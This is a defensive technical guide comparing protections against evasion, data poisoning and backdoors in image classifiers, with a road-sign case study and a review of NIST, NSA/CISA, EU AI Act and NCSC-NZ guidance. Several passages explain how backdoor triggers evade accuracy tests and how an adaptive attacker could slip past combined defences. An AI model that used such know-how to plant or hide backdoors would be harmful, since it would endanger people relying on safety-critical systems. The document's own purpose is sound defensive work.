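A developer choosing defences should start from what an attacker could alter: the training data, the inputs to the finished model, or both. The table compares four kinds of defence across four threats. "Designed for it" means that a method is intended to counter the threat, not that it always works. Influence-limiting training covers differentially private training and voting among separately trained models. Data provenance controls are records and checks that show where training data came from and who has changed it.

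| Threat | Adversarial training | Data sanitisation | Influence-limiting training | Data provenance controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Designed for it | Does not address it | Does not address it | Does not address it |
| Availability poisoning | Helps if labels are correct and the attacker's changes fit within ε | Designed for it | Helps if the poisons are few | Helps if the data were clean when first recorded |
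| Targeted poisoning | Helps against some clean-label attacks, if ε is large enough | Helps if the poisons stand out | Designed for it | Helps if the data were clean when first recorded |
| Backdoor | Helps if the changes used in training disturb the trigger; otherwise may make things worse | Designed for it | Designed for it | Helps if the data were clean when first recorded |

The first column refers to ordinary adversarial training. Geiping and colleagues' version, which trains against simulated poisons, is designed for targeted poisoning.

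### Provenance and access controls

Filters and robust training methods start work once the data have arrived, whereas provenance controls try to keep poison out. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a chain of checks:

1. The supplier publishes a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of every file.
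2. The buyer recomputes the hashes on download and discards any file that doesn't match.
3. The buyer inspects the data, signs the dataset and stores it in a database that accepts new entries but no silent edits. Anyone who permanently crops or resizes an image adds the new version as a separate entry.
4. Before each training run, the buyer verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the buyer aborts the run and audits the database.

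Access controls limit who can add entries, and signatures identify who did.

A matching hash shows only that a file is the one the supplier recorded, so it doesn't reveal poison that was in the file before then. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers once submitted many similar versions of one ransomware program through a popular virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service misclassify it. Hashes would not have helped, because the files arrived exactly as the attackers had sent them.

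The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. This certification would not cover poison that nobody has found yet. For data from web crawls, they suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would lose genuine images that appear only once.

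Provenance records are also useful after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a failure in the deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. If the developer knows who supplied those examples, they can remove everything else from the same supplier too.

### A road-sign classifier trained on purchased images

Suppose a company buys 100,000 labelled photographs of road signs, 10,000 from each of ten suppliers, and trains a classifier on them for use in cars. The company faces all four threats.

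An attacker can attempt evasion without access to the purchase, since anyone can put stickers on a sign. Stickers exceed a small limit on the change to each pixel, so the company should also train against sticker-like patches, and measure accuracy on real signs with stickers as well as on computed adversarial examples.

Availability poisoning would show up as low accuracy if the company tested the network on photographs it took itself. A test on purchased images held back from training could miss it. If the supplier had added one faint pattern to every stop sign and another to every speed-limit sign, the held-back images would have the same patterns. The network would score well on them and then fail on the road.

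An attacker might instead want the classifier to misread one particular, unaltered stop sign. This is hard to achieve because a car's camera sees the sign from many distances and in changing light. It is also hard to detect, since one wrong answer among 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The company could photograph the most important signs, retrain the classifier ten times, leaving out a different supplier's images each time, and test each version on the photographs. If the answer for one sign changes when a supplier's images are left out, those images are worth inspecting.

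A backdoor is probably the most serious threat here, because a supplier controls both the images and the labels, and an accomplice can add the trigger to a sign later. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss it, as they would have missed the yellow-square backdoor in *BadNets*. If the company paid a second firm to relabel the images without seeing the first labels, this would expose stop signs labelled as speed limits. The company would have to rely on filters or voting against a clean-label backdoor, because its images are labelled correctly.

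Voting works better here if the company uses its provenance records to split the images by supplier. Deep Partition Aggregation assigns images to models by hash, which would spread a bad supplier's 10,000 images across all the models. With one model per supplier, a bad supplier controls one vote in ten, however many of its images are poisoned. A vote of 7 to 3 would at worst become 6 to 4. The protection fails if several suppliers got their images from the same poisoned source. Each model also has only a tenth of the data to learn from.

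The company can test for a backdoor by putting stickers of various colours and shapes on stop signs, though it cannot try them all. Trigger reconstruction automatically searches for a pattern that reliably makes the model assign images to one class. Vassilev and colleagues note that this approach assumes a trigger in a fixed position, which a sticker on a real sign may not have. The company can also plant its own backdoor in a copy of the purchase and see whether its filters find it. This tests the filters against one known attack, so a pass is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

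### Why two good scores can hide a backdoor

Let f be the trained classifier and T(x) the image x with the trigger added. Clean accuracy depends on f(x), robust accuracy on f(x + δ) for every change δ within ε, and attack success rate on f(T(x)).

If the trigger changes an image by more than ε, T(x) lies outside the region that robust accuracy covers. Neither accuracy figure then covers inputs with the trigger, so both can be high while the attack succeeds every time. The two-coordinate example behaved this way after adversarial training.

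A trigger smaller than ε does affect robust accuracy, because every image on which it works counts as a failure. For images outside the attacker's chosen class,

robust accuracy ≤ 1 − attack success rate.

A backdoor that works 90% of the time therefore limits robust accuracy on those images to 10%. But if the backdoor affects only stop signs, which make up 4% of the test set, it may lower the overall score by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The company should report robust accuracy separately for each type of sign. Even then, the measured figure may be too high, because PGD can miss the trigger.

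### The cost of combining defences

No single column of the table covers every threat, but combined defences can interfere with one another. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, while voting gives each model less. Voting already lowers accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10, and adding adversarial training would probably lower it further and require several times as much compute to train each model.

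Filtering can invalidate the certificate from voting, because the proof assumes that each training example affects only one model. If the company first runs spectral signatures on all the purchased images, a single poisoned image can change which clean images the filter removes, which alters the training data of many models. Running the filter separately on each model's data avoids this, but leaves fewer examples to compare in each run.

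Provenance checks and a second round of labelling cost money but do not make training harder, so they are a sensible place to start. Filtering comes next, since it usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Adversarial training is worth its drawbacks if attackers can alter the inputs to the trained model, as they can with road signs. Voting or strong differential privacy best suits a developer who needs a guarantee and can accept lower accuracy.

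### Testing against an attacker who knows the defences

Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 13 published defences against evasion. Vassilev and colleagues cite this study and recommend testing new defences in the same way. Defences that are used together also need to be tested together. An attacker who knows the road-sign company's methods could use correct labels to get past the second labelling firm, few enough images to escape the filter, and a sticker too bold for adversarial training to disrupt. Separate tests of the three defences might never include such an attack.

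Adaptive tests take a lot of compute for poisoning because each attempt requires a new training run. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 independent runs without a success, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Geiping and colleagues' defence took 4 hours and 14 minutes to train from scratch, so 59 runs would take about 250 hours, plus the time needed to craft the poisons.

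Tests should also include crude attacks, because a high score against PGD does not show that a model can cope with them. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

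### What official texts recommend

Vassilev and colleagues give each threat its own list of defences in their NIST report:

- For evasion, adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which tries to prove that no change within a set limit can alter the model's answer.
- For availability poisoning, data sanitisation and robust training.
- For targeted poisoning, access controls, sanitisation, provenance records and differential privacy.
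- For backdoors, sanitisation, trigger reconstruction, inspection of the finished model and certified defences.

Adversarial training is on none of the poisoning lists. The report is voluntary guidance and creates no legal duties.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, and adversarial examples or model evasion separately. In the Act, model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components used in training. Ius Laboris, an alliance of law firms, observes that the Act does little to explain these threats or indicate appropriate measures. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* is meant to cover technical and organisational measures, and its scope uses the same categories.

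These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish its work.

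Even then, Article 15 might not apply directly to the road-sign company. Motor vehicles are among the products listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which mostly remain under their own sector's laws. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, those laws will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course".

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners separates the threats less clearly. It defines data poisoning as corruption of the learning process, but says attackers introduce adversarial examples "into datasets". It gives a single list of defences for poisoning, adversarial examples and the extraction of private training data. The list includes anomaly detection, sanitisation and ensembles of models, but not adversarial training.

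The same guidance suggests using data augmentation to "outnumber" a few poisons. But if the developer makes nine variations of every image, the poisons multiply too, and their share of the data stays the same. Augmenting only trusted images would lower that share, but Souly and colleagues found that dilution did little against a simple backdoor. The guidance also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual changes as a sign of drift in the input data, but a backdoor may cause neither until someone uses the trigger.

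In March 2026, Australia's cybersecurity agency and partners in seven other countries revised their advice on AI supply chains. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), treats data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion as separate risks and links each to the matching NIST categories. It advises organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it before use, and warns that hashes don't detect changes made before publication.

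But it also claims that adversarial training "strengthens [the model's] resistance to poisoned data". Experiments support this only under the conditions in the table, which do not cover a bold trigger like one a road-sign supplier might plant.
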